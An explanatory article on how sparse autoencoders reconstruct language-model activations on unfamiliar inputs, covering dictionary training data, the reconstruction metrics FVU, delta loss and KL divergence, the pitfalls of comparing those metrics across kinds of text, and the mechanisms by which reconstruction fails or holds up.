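# How well sparse autoencoders reconstruct out-of-distribution inputs

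## What does a sparse autoencoder reconstruct, and which inputs are unfamiliar to it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few learned parts. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs because the raw internal state is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The learned parts often match something a person can name, such as Chinese text or a refusal to answer.

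An SAE's reconstruction is only approximate. The SAE learns its features from one particular body of text, but people then use it on other kinds of text, including other languages, unusual formats and prompts written to get around a model's safety training. More people have made claims about how good the reconstruction is on such text than have measured it.

### Activations and the residual stream

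A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 activations, each containing 4,096 numbers.

Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream, a vector that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. Within a layer, attention adds information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds the result of processing each token by itself. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, describe the stream as the main path for information through the model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe it as the bottleneck between the earlier layers and all the later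 ones. A large error in the stream affects everything the model computes afterwards. Researchers also train SAEs on the separate outputs of attention and the MLP. Each of these outputs is usually a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in one tends to disturb the rest of the model only a little.

### Encoding and decoding

Call the activation x. The SAE turns it into a list of feature strengths, z, and then turns z back into an approximation of x:

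z = ReLU(Wx + b)

reconstruction = Dz

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W has one row per feature. Multiplying W by x gives each feature a score, b shifts the scores, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Features whose scores remain positive are active. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is a unit-length direction in activation space, and Dz adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's score. (Many SAEs, including Gemma Scope's, also add a constant vector at the end.) The full set of directions is the dictionary, and each feature is one entry.

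The interpretability company Goodfire has released such a dictionary for layer 19 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It holds 65,536 features, of which about 91 are active on an average token, so the decoder has to rebuild the activation's 4,096 numbers from about 91 directions and their strengths. The dictionary is much larger than the activation because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents far more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*).

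Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following quantity small, on average, over the activations of the training text:

loss = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared length of the difference between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and the decomposition would be no easier to read than the activation. A larger λ means fewer active features and more error. Some error therefore remains even on ordinary text, and a claim that an SAE reconstructs some input badly is meaningful only relative to that baseline.

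No feature represents the remainder, so a researcher who uses features to find out, for example, why a model complied with a dangerous request cannot see whatever Dz leaves out, even if the model relies on it heavily. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that Goodfire's SAEs capture only part of what the model computes, and gives limited training data as one reason.

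### Keeping the number of features small

The penalty in the loss above, the sum of the strengths, is called the L1 penalty, and the early SAEs for language models used it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that it also pulls every active strength toward zero. Suppose an activation lies exactly along one dictionary direction, with strength a. If the SAE reconstructs it with strength z along that direction alone, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the reconstruction is slightly too short even though the dictionary matches the activation's direction perfectly.

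Gao and colleagues instead use TopK, in which the encoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for a penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error.

JumpReLU, the method behind Gemma Scope, gives each feature its own threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is on L0, the number of active features. Each active feature adds λ to the penalty regardless of its strength, so shrinking it doesn't lower the penalty while it stays active. Because L0 changes in jumps, it has no usable gradient for training, so Lieberum and colleagues estimate one.

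The practical difference for unfamiliar inputs is that the number of active features varies from token to token with an L1 penalty or JumpReLU but is fixed with TopK. If k is 50, a routine comma and each token of a garbled line all get 50 features. An activation unlike the training data can therefore produce extra features, extra error, or both in an L1 or JumpReLU dictionary, whereas a TopK dictionary can only choose different features and leave more error. Suresh and colleagues restricted their experiments to L1 dictionaries because their method depends on a feature count that can rise.

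*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) keeps JumpReLU but uses a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the number of active features and a target. Google's model card lists targets from 10–20 active features up to 60–150. The penalty applies only during training. Afterwards the thresholds stay fixed, and an unusual token can still activate far more features than the target.

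### What the public dictionaries learned from

To train an SAE, researchers run text through a trained language model, collect the activations and fit the SAE to reconstruct them. An SAE therefore depends on two training corpora, the language model's and its own, which are rarely the same.

Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 2 models, but the text used to train it came from the pretraining distribution of the previous generation, Gemma 1. Google's *Gemma* report (2024) describes that distribution as "primarily-English data from web documents, mathematics, and code". Gemma 2 was trained on a similar mixture, which *Gemma 2* (2024) describes as mostly English and including web documents, code and science articles.

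The training data for a model and its dictionaries differ far more in amount than in content. The smallest Gemma 2 model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, while each Gemma Scope dictionary was trained on 4 to 16 billion, or 0.2% to 0.8% as many. A language or format that makes up a tiny share of the mixture could still have given the model many examples but the dictionary very few.

Gemma Scope 2 uses a considerably broader mixture. McDougall and colleagues drew their text from the pretraining distribution of Gemma 3. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google used a larger share of multilingual data for Gemma 3 than for Gemma 2, adding both text in single languages and parallel text (the same passage in two languages). NVIDIA's *Gemma 3 model* page lists the training data as covering over 140 languages. Some of these may be rare in the data, but any weakness of the first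 Gemma Scope outside English need not carry over to the second.

For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues further trained the finished pretraining dictionaries on conversations. The users' prompts came from the public collections OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models generated the replies.

Goodfire trained its sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B only on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of one million conversations between 210,000 users and 25 language models (Zheng et al., 2023). The conversations are in more than 150 languages, most commonly English, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire reports that it tried several combinations of datasets for an earlier autoencoder, on Llama 3 8B, and chose this one because it gave the most effective features for chat applications. That criterion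 suits a chat product, but it is weak evidence that the dataset covers legal documents or source code well.

Before releasing its dictionary, Goodfire deleted features that it considered harmful, most of them tied to graphic descriptions of criminal content. McGrath and colleagues put the removals at about 30% of the Llama 3.1 8B features, including "dead" features that never activate. The public dictionary may therefore reconstruct some material poorly even though that material was in its training data. Anyone who measures its error on harmful prompts has to account for the deletions before attributing the error to unfamiliarity.

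Other suites made other choices:

- He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 dictionaries on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a modified TopK method. The text was SlimPajama, a public corpus made up mostly of web pages.
- The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, trained TopK dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models on in-house pretraining data, which outsiders cannot inspect.
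- He, Wang and colleagues trained JumpReLU dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3 on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text.

### Unfamiliar to the model or to the dictionary

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the training data. For an SAE, that can mean the data used to train the language model or the data used to train the SAE itself, and an input can be unfamiliar to either one without being unfamiliar to the other.

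The cleanest example of an input that is new to both the model and the SAE is the misspellings that Suresh and colleagues put into TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos. They had trained a 25-million-parameter model on the original stories, and then SAEs on the model's activations over the same 650 million tokens.

The opposite mismatch, in which the dictionary is trained on a kind of text that the model was not, is easy to produce. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, ran collections of instructions and answers through Pythia, a family of open models not trained to follow instructions, and fitted dictionaries to the resulting activations. This text is only mildly unfamiliar to Pythia, since most instructions are plain English.

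| | Familiar to the SAE | Unfamiliar to the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the language model** | An English web page, with Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope | A chat conversation, with a Qwen3 chat model and a dictionary that learned from educational web text |
| **Unfamiliar to the language model** | Instruction data, with Pythia and a dictionary that learned from the same data (Cho and colleagues) | Misspelled stories, with a model and a dictionary that both learned from clean ones (Suresh and colleagues) |

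The top right cell, which people overlook, covers inputs that are familiar to the model but not to the dictionary. The clearest example is the marker that opens every sequence in Gemma 2. Lieberum and colleagues excluded its activations from the training of Gemma Scope, along with those of the end marker and padding. Photographs are another example, because some Gemma 3 models accept images but the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries were trained on text.

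Familiarity is a matter of degree in all four cells, and it depends more on activations than on words, because an SAE never receives the text itself. An SAE has no special difficulty reconstructing a strange sentence if the sentence's activations resemble the training activations. A conversation may also be more familiar to an SAE trained on web text than the table suggests.

The bottom left cell has received little study. For this case, Cho and colleagues tested whether two training runs with different random starting points find the same features. On the larger of two Pythia models, 29% of features matched when the autoencoders were trained on text the model had generated, compared with 13% for the instruction dataset FLAN. On the smaller model, the figures were 71% and 61%, and another instruction dataset, Alpaca, did almost as well as the model's own text. Training on data foreign to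 the model seems able to make the learned features less stable, but not reliably, and stability is different from accurate reconstruction.

Suresh and colleagues largely treat being unfamiliar to the model and being unfamiliar to the SAE as the same thing, writing of how "the LLM, and thus the SAE by proxy" responds to an input. This is harmless in their toy experiment, because the model and the SAE learned from identical text. It is much less safe for Llama 3.1 8B and Goodfire's SAE, which was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Llama was pretrained on far more text than a million chats, so a prompt can be unlike anything in that dataset and still be ordinary for Llama. High reconstruction error on such a prompt would be evidence of a gap in the SAE's dictionary, but not of unusual processing in the model.

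It is often unclear whether an input is unfamiliar to the sparse autoencoder, to the language model, or to both. Gemma Scope's autoencoders did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, and Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the autoencoders were trained on mostly English text. But Gemma 2 was also trained on mostly English text, so Europarl may be unfamiliar to the language model too.

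## How is reconstruction quality measured, and can the scores be compared across kinds of text?

Calling Europarl the worst case for Gemma Scope requires choosing a score for reconstruction quality, and researchers use at least half a dozen. Some scores compare the reconstruction with the original activation. Others measure how much the language model's predictions change when it runs with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. Most of these scores also vary with the kind of text, even when the SAE reconstructs each kind equally well.

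The example for all of these measures is Gemma Scope's published dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its scores come from the page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public dictionaries. The test text was the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text.

### Comparing activations

Write x̂ for the reconstruction of an activation x, and number the tokens of the test text from 1 to N. The simplest score is the average reconstruction error:

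mean squared error = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

Some software also divides the squared error by the number of coordinates in the activation, as in Neuronpedia's figure of 1.54. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates per activation, so the error has a squared length of about 3,550 and a length of about 60. The activations have an average length of 149.

Mean squared error depends on the scale of the activations. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that it varies a lot between layers and between models, because later layers tend to have longer activation vectors. It also varies between texts. If one text's activation vectors are twice as long as another's, the same proportional error gives four times the mean squared error.

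The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for scale by dividing the error by the spread of the activations around their mean, x̄:

FVU = Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

explained variance = 1 − FVU

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than returning the mean for every input. Scores above 1 are possible, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out, because the error can exceed the variance. The Gemma Scope dictionary has an explained variance of 0.75, so its FVU is 0.25.

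Cosine similarity compares only directions:

cosine similarity = (x · x̂) / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

The example dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.92. Its reconstructions are about 7% too short, with an average length of 138 instead of 149, but cosine similarity doesn't measure length. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models choose their output language, uses a stricter score, 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖. Using the average lengths above and an error length of about 60, the example dictionary would score roughly 1 − 60/149, or 0.60.

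The same reconstructions score 0.60, 0.75 or 0.92, depending on the formula. A cosine similarity of 0.92 on English and an explained variance of 0.75 on Arabic would therefore be no evidence that the SAE reconstructs Arabic less well.

Part of the gap comes from the mean. Activations at a given layer usually share a component that an SAE can reproduce with a constant vector, and cosine similarity counts this component in full. In the example, the squared error is about 16% of the activations' squared length but 25% of their variance. *SharedSAE* (2026), which fits one dictionary to several language models, divides the squared error by squared length during training but by variance during evaluation.

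### Comparing predictions

To find out how much an error matters to the model, researchers replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compare the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The difference is the delta loss:

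delta loss = loss with SAE − original loss

For the Gemma Scope dictionary, the loss rises from 2.94 to 3.05, a delta loss of 0.11. This means the probability the model assigns to the correct token falls by about 10%, as a geometric average.

Is 0.11 a lot? Loss recovered tries to answer this by comparing the damage with that of deleting the activation altogether:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with deletion − original loss)

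*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses this formula and deletes the activation by setting it to zero. An SAE that always returned zero would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, uses an equivalent formula.

With the activation deleted, Gemma 2 2B has a loss of 12.44. The loss recovered is therefore 1 − 0.11/9.50, or 0.988. This score is high, but almost any reconstruction looks good against this baseline, because 12.44 is about the loss the model would have if it guessed uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

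The problem gets worse when the text changes. In an invented example, the second text is easier to predict, as a standard software licence might be, but the SAE does much more damage on it. The loss with deletion can stay at 12.44 because uniform guessing gives the same loss on every text.

| | The Pile | Invented second text |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 2.94 | 1.50 |
| Loss with SAE | 3.05 | 2.05 |
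| Loss with deletion | 12.44 | 12.44 |
| Delta loss | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Loss recovered | 0.988 | 0.950 |

The delta loss is five times larger, and the probability of the correct token falls by about 42% instead of 10%. But loss recovered is still 0.95, so a reader who saw only that figure would probably conclude that the SAE works well on both texts.

The score can make a reconstruction look better than it is, as Gao and colleagues found with GPT-4. Their SAE, which had 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer this comparison with a weaker model, which requires knowing how loss falls as training compute grows. Comparing results across kinds of text would require that curve for each kind.

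Delta loss has a blind spot of its own, since it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gives that token a probability of 20% both with and without the SAE but spreads the other 80% over completely different words. The delta loss is zero, although the predictions have changed a great deal. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes every token v in the vocabulary into account:

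KL divergence = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

P is the model's original distribution over next tokens, and Q is its distribution with the SAE in place. Researchers average the KL divergence over the text. SAEBench also has a normalised version, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* gives as 1 minus the ratio of the KL divergence with the SAE to the KL divergence with deletion. For the example dictionary, the two divergences are 0.10 and 10.06, so the normalised score is 0.99. This score makes the reconstruction look better than it is, for the same reason that loss recovered does.

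KL divergence and delta loss can give opposite results. The dictionaries in *ScopeSAE* (2026) lower the model's loss below its original value, so their delta loss is negative, but their KL divergence is more than four times that of a TopK SAE with the same number of active features. Their normalised squared error is also higher, at 0.24 against 0.13. *ScopeSAE* attributes these results to the reconstruction dropping parts of the activation that do not help to predict the next token, which sharpens the predictions. That may be an advantage for some uses, but it is still a departure from what the original model computed, and delta loss alone would not show this to someone studying that computation.

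### What shifts with the text

FVU can differ between two kinds of text even when the reconstruction error is the same, because it divides the error by the variance of the activations, and that variance depends on the text. A collection of near-identical forms, for example, produces activations that vary little. If the error stays at 25 units while the variance falls from 100 to 50, FVU doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

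The choice of mean matters as well. *SharedSAE* uses the mean of the text under evaluation, while Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use the mean of the SAE's training activations. On text like the training data, the two means nearly coincide. On other text they can be far apart, and the spread around the training mean m is then larger:

(1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − m‖² = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² + ‖x̄ − m‖²

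Suppose an SAE has an error of 25 and a variance of 100 on its training text, for an FVU of 0.25. On text in a new language, the error is 40, the variance around that text's own mean is 80, and the squared distance between the two means is also 80. The FVU is then 40/80, or 0.50, if variance is measured around the new text's mean, but 40/(80 + 80), or 0.25, if it is measured around the training mean. The second score equals the training score, so the SAE appears to reconstruct the new language as well as its training text.

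Either the training mean or the new text's mean is a valid baseline for the score. With the training mean, the score partly measures how well the SAE represents the shift from the old kind of text to the new one, whereas with the new text's mean it measures only how well the SAE tells the new tokens apart. A paper that compares languages has to state which mean it used.

The variant of explained variance in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is riskier for unfamiliar text because its numerator is the variance of the error instead of the error's average squared length. An error that is the same for every token therefore doesn't count. For example, a model's activations might include a "Finnish" direction on every token of Finnish text. If the SAE's dictionary has no feature for that direction, the SAE would make nearly the same error on every token, and the score would leave it out.

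Explained variance scores are also harder to compare because some software has used an older formula. This formula divides each token's error by that token's own squared distance from the mean and then averages the ratios, which gives extra weight to tokens near the mean. The list of SAEBench metrics in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) includes a "legacy" version of explained variance and labels its formula incorrect.

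Even a correctly calculated FVU can hide most of the error. In many models, a few tokens, often the first in the sequence, have enormous values in a few coordinates. These are called massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that they can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so it dominates the score. If w is its share of the variance, then approximately:

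total FVU = (1 − w) × FVU outside the dominant direction

Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

FVU is hard to compare across texts because w, the dominant direction's share of the variance, can change. If w rises from 90% to 95%, FVU outside the dominant direction can double from 0.30 to 0.60 while total FVU stays at 0.03. Text length alone might cause such a change. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first position cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. The first token is 5% of a 20-token prompt but only 0.1% of a 1,000-token document, so a set of short jailbreak prompts could get a lower FVU than a set of web pages just because first tokens make up more of its text.

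How much the dominant direction affects FVU depends on the dictionary. Delisle and Tan calculated the ratio of FVU outside the dominant direction to total FVU for several public suites. The median was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope. The Qwen-Scope figure is partly unfair, since the Qwen Team had removed extreme activations from the training data. When Delisle and Tan left out the most extreme activations, about 0.8% of the total at the layers they tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

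Scores based on the model's predictions also depend on the text, mainly on how predictable it is. A model can't predict a string of random characters with or without an SAE, so even a badly distorted activation adds little loss. On a software licence, the model assigns most of the correct tokens a probability near 1, so distortion can add far more loss. A small delta loss on garbled text is therefore weak evidence of a good reconstruction.

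Loss recovered also depends on what "deleting" an activation means. *SharedSAE* replaces it with the mean activation instead of zero, which usually raises the loss less and so gives a lower score for the same reconstruction. If the loss with deletion fell to an invented 8.00 on both texts in the table above, loss recovered would be 0.978 for the Pile and 0.915 for the second text. Here, too, the mean could come from the training text or from the new one. The mean of a Finnish text may give later layers the information that the text is Finnish, which would make it a stricter baseline than the mean of an English text.

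### Why error and loss are not interchangeable

Errors of the same size can damage the model by different amounts, so a measure of one can't replace a measure of the other. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested this on the residual stream of GPT-2 small by replacing each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. This suggested that SAEs make systematic mistakes in directions the model relies on, and that lowering the squared error might not make a reconstruction more faithful.

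Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* but thought the comparison unfair. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A completely random direction mostly points where they hardly vary, and the model seems to be less sensitive there. For a more realistic disturbance, they used the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, scaled to the length of the SAE's error.

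With these baselines, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, SAE errors did about as much damage as the realistic disturbances, though results varied considerably between layers. The reply weakens the case that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Squared error is still an unreliable measure of damage, because in both experiments errors of the same length could have very different effects. On unfamiliar text, the direction of the error could change as well as its size.

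Lee and Heimersheim also tested "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output distribution. These tend to have low KL divergence, meaning they preserve the model's predictions well, despite high squared error.

Loss and FVU can also give different results when a dictionary trained on one model is used on another. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write replies, then reconstructed the activations with two sets of dictionaries, one trained on the base model and one on the chat model. The base model's dictionaries raised the loss by almost as little as the chat model's did, but had worse FVU. They suggest that chat training gives the model some new features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a dictionary can miss something the model represents about an unfamiliar input and still barely raise the loss.

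Any report should therefore include both activation error and downstream loss. Lieberum and colleagues treat delta loss as their main measure and FVU as a secondary one, and He and colleagues also treat explained variance as secondary when evaluating their Qwen3 dictionaries. For unfamiliar inputs, it seems better not to rank the two measures. A large error with little added loss suggests that the SAE is missing features that barely affect prediction, or that the model could not predict the text anyway. If a small error adds a lot of loss, that suggests the SAE is failing in a direction that strongly affects prediction.

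### What a fair comparison should report

Scores can be compared across kinds of text only if the samples match. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B is close to zero at the start of a sequence and rises steeply over the first few tokens. For the residual stream, it keeps rising before it levels off. Thirty-token prompts will therefore tend to have lower error than long documents, whatever they are about. A fair test uses sequences of equal length, or compares the same positions, and leaves out the same special tokens in both texts.

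For each kind of text, the report should then give:

- the original loss, the loss with the SAE and the loss with deletion, so that readers can calculate delta loss and loss recovered themselves, along with KL divergence;
- the mean squared error and the variance separately, the FVU with both possible means, and the FVU outside any dominant direction;
- L0, which can rise on unfamiliar text unless the dictionary uses TopK;
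- the variation between documents, since a few strange ones can move an average.

Published comparisons usually report less. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, compares dictionaries on their training mixture and on Wikipedia text by L0, explained variance and loss recovered. Scores can also be noisy. Lieberum and colleagues could not clearly establish how delta loss changes with position because it varied too much. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports that SAEBench's quality metrics vary more between random seeds on the same SAE than the field assumes.

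Even if all of these figures are sound, the new text may simply be harder to reconstruct. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) addresses a similar problem in SAEs that predict a neighbouring passage, which is harder than reconstructing the passage they receive. It compares each SAE with a reference predictor for the same task, because raw explained variance mixes the quality of the SAE with the difficulty of the task. For unfamiliar text, the natural reference is a second dictionary trained on that text, with the same number of features and the same L0. That dictionary would still leave some error regardless of its size, and only the first dictionary's error beyond that level is due to unfamiliarity.

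## Why does reconstruction get worse on unfamiliar inputs, and why does it sometimes hold up?

An SAE can reconstruct activations from unfamiliar text poorly because its decoder lacks a needed direction, or because its encoder doesn't activate the right features even though the decoder has them. Reconstruction can still hold up because the decoder has tens of thousands of directions, and a few of them may happen to add up to something close to the new activation.

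### Missing directions

Suppose activations have three coordinates, and an SAE's dictionary has two features, one along each of the first two axes. The training text never produced activity along the third axis, so a feature for that axis would not have lowered the training loss, and training did not create one. A new text then produces the activation (3, 0, 4). The closest the decoder can get is (3, 0, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 4), with a squared length of 16. The activation's squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, so the SAE leaves 16/25, or 64%, of it unexplained.

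Real dictionaries are less rigid. Goodfire's has 16 times as many directions as an activation has coordinates, which is probably enough to build any activation exactly if all the features could be active at once. But only a tiny fraction are active on any one token, so a direction is missing from a real dictionary when no small set of features can reproduce it.

### Rare concepts

A sparse autoencoder can fail to learn a feature for a concept that appears in its training text. The number of features is fixed and training lowers the average error, so a feature's value depends on how often its concept occurs and how much error the feature removes each time.

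Suppose an SAE's dictionary has room for one more feature. Without a feature, concept A adds 10 to the squared error on one token in a thousand, which raises the average error by 0.01. Concept B adds 100 on one token in a million, which raises the average by 0.0001. Training therefore gives the feature to A, although B adds ten times as much error wherever it occurs. Leaving out B barely changes the average error on the training text, but it adds 100 to the average error on a new text where B occurs on every token.

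In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this competition on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The researchers trained four types of SAE, each with room for exactly 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three types, including JumpReLU, recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

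When Korznikov and colleagues made every artificial feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so it seems to miss features because they are rare. The other three types still recovered almost none, so they must have some other problem too. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those of a real language model.

A shortage of examples is probably not the main reason that dictionaries leave out rare concepts. The shortest Gemma Scope training runs used 4 billion tokens, and a concept that occurs once in 300,000 tokens would appear about 13,000 times in that much text. A larger dictionary trained on the same text could have room for such a concept, but it could not learn one that the text lacks.

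### An encoder tuned to other text

Even if the dictionary has the right direction, the encoder may not use it. In the SAEs that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, the score of feature i is

scoreᵢ = wᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the feature's row in the encoder, c is the constant vector that the decoder adds back at the end, and bᵢ is the feature's bias. Training sets c, the biases and any JumpReLU thresholds to suit the training activations.

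If the average activation of a new text differs from the training average by a vector d, the average score of feature i shifts by wᵢ · d. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and usually scores 3 when its concept is present. A shift of −1.5 lowers the score to 1.5, so the feature stays off and the SAE misses a concept it has learned. A shift of +1.5 can raise a background score of 1 to 2.5, which switches the feature on for unrelated tokens.

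Researchers could use artificial data to measure how much a shifted mean alone worsens reconstruction. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds activations from a sparse sum of known features plus a constant offset, and varies the offset from about 1 to 50 times the spread of the activations. With the same setup, researchers could train an SAE on data with one offset and test it on data with another.

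Reconstruction can also get worse when the length of the activations changes. Suppose an activation consists of two features at right angles, with strengths of 6 and 3, and both have a JumpReLU threshold of 2. The SAE reconstructs it perfectly. If a new text produces the same activation at half the length, the strengths become 3 and 1.5, and the weaker feature drops out. The squared error is 2.25 out of a squared length of 11.25, or 20%, although the direction of the activation hasn't changed. Doubling the length can cause the opposite problem, because a stray score of 1.2 becomes 2.4 and crosses the threshold.

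An L1 penalty also makes short activations harder to reconstruct, because it lowers each feature's strength by a roughly fixed amount, which is a larger share of a weak feature's strength.

Gao and colleagues avoid the length problem by rescaling every activation to length 1 before encoding it and measuring the error on the rescaled version. A text that only makes activations longer or shorter then doesn't affect the score, but one that changes their average direction still does.

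Researchers can separate encoder failures from missing directions by freezing the decoder and searching for a better set of features for each activation. Engels and colleagues did this for Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using a step-by-step search called gradient pursuit that was limited to as many features as the encoder had used. FVU fell by only 3–5%. The search is approximate, so a better one might lower FVU further, but the encoder doesn't seem to be the main source of error on ordinary text. If the same search lowered FVU much more on Finnish text, for example, that would suggest the dictionary has useful directions for Finnish that the encoder fails to use.

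### Extra features or extra error

The sparsity method affects whether an unfamiliar input raises the reconstruction error or L0, the number of active features, because TopK fixes L0 while JumpReLU and L1 let it vary. Suppose each token of an ordinary text involves about 50 concepts and each token of an unusual text involves 60, and the dictionary has learned all of them. A TopK dictionary with k = 50 has to drop ten of the 60, so its error rises. A JumpReLU or L1 dictionary can activate all 60, so its L0 rises and its error may hardly change. Someone who monitored only the error would then miss the difference between the two texts.

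*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a TopK dictionary to detect unfamiliar inputs. TopK fixes the number of active features per input, so any signal has to come from the reconstruction error or from which features are active and how strongly. L1 dictionaries let that number vary. In the toy model that Suresh and colleagues studied with L1 dictionaries, a typo in every word raised the number of distinct features by nearly 30%.

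However, L0 doesn't have to rise on unfamiliar text. The encoder computes all the scores in one step and activates each feature whose score is high enough. It gets no feedback from the reconstruction error, so it doesn't add features to reduce a large error. An activation that matches none of the encoder's rows may therefore activate fewer features than usual and leave a large error. For example, with the half-length activation above, L0 falls from 2 to 1 as the error rises.

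### Good reconstructions from unrelated features

Suresh and colleagues expect high error on inputs far from anything the language model has learned to represent, even when the SAE uses extra features, because a sparse sum can't reproduce such inputs well. This seems plausible as a tendency, but the three-coordinate example shows why it isn't guaranteed.

Suppose the first axis stands for legal text and the third for Finnish, so (3, 0, 4) is the activation for a Finnish contract. Now add a third feature to the dictionary, with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which the SAE learned from chemistry papers. With a strength of 5, it gives

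5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 0, 4)

The reconstruction error falls from 64% to zero, but the only active feature is the one for chemistry. A researcher who read the features would find no sign of Finnish or law, and could not tell from the error that anything was missing.

The encoder does have to activate the right features. If it also activates the legal feature at a strength of 3, the reconstruction becomes (6, 0, 4), with a squared error of 9. This can't happen in a TopK dictionary with k = 1 and encoder rows equal to the decoder directions, because only the highest-scoring feature is kept, and the chemistry feature scores 5 while the legal feature scores 3.

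An exact match like this is unlikely in thousands of dimensions, but partial matches are common. A single feature at an angle θ to an activation can explain a fraction cos²θ of its squared length, and several features can each explain a part. A larger dictionary has more features that might match. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary, with directions packed densely throughout the space, could reconstruct anything perfectly with one active feature but would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

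Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 random decoder directions, which they kept fixed so that training could change only how the SAE used them. With about 160 active features, it explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained JumpReLU dictionary. When they let each direction move a little, keeping its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more, the SAE explained 79%.

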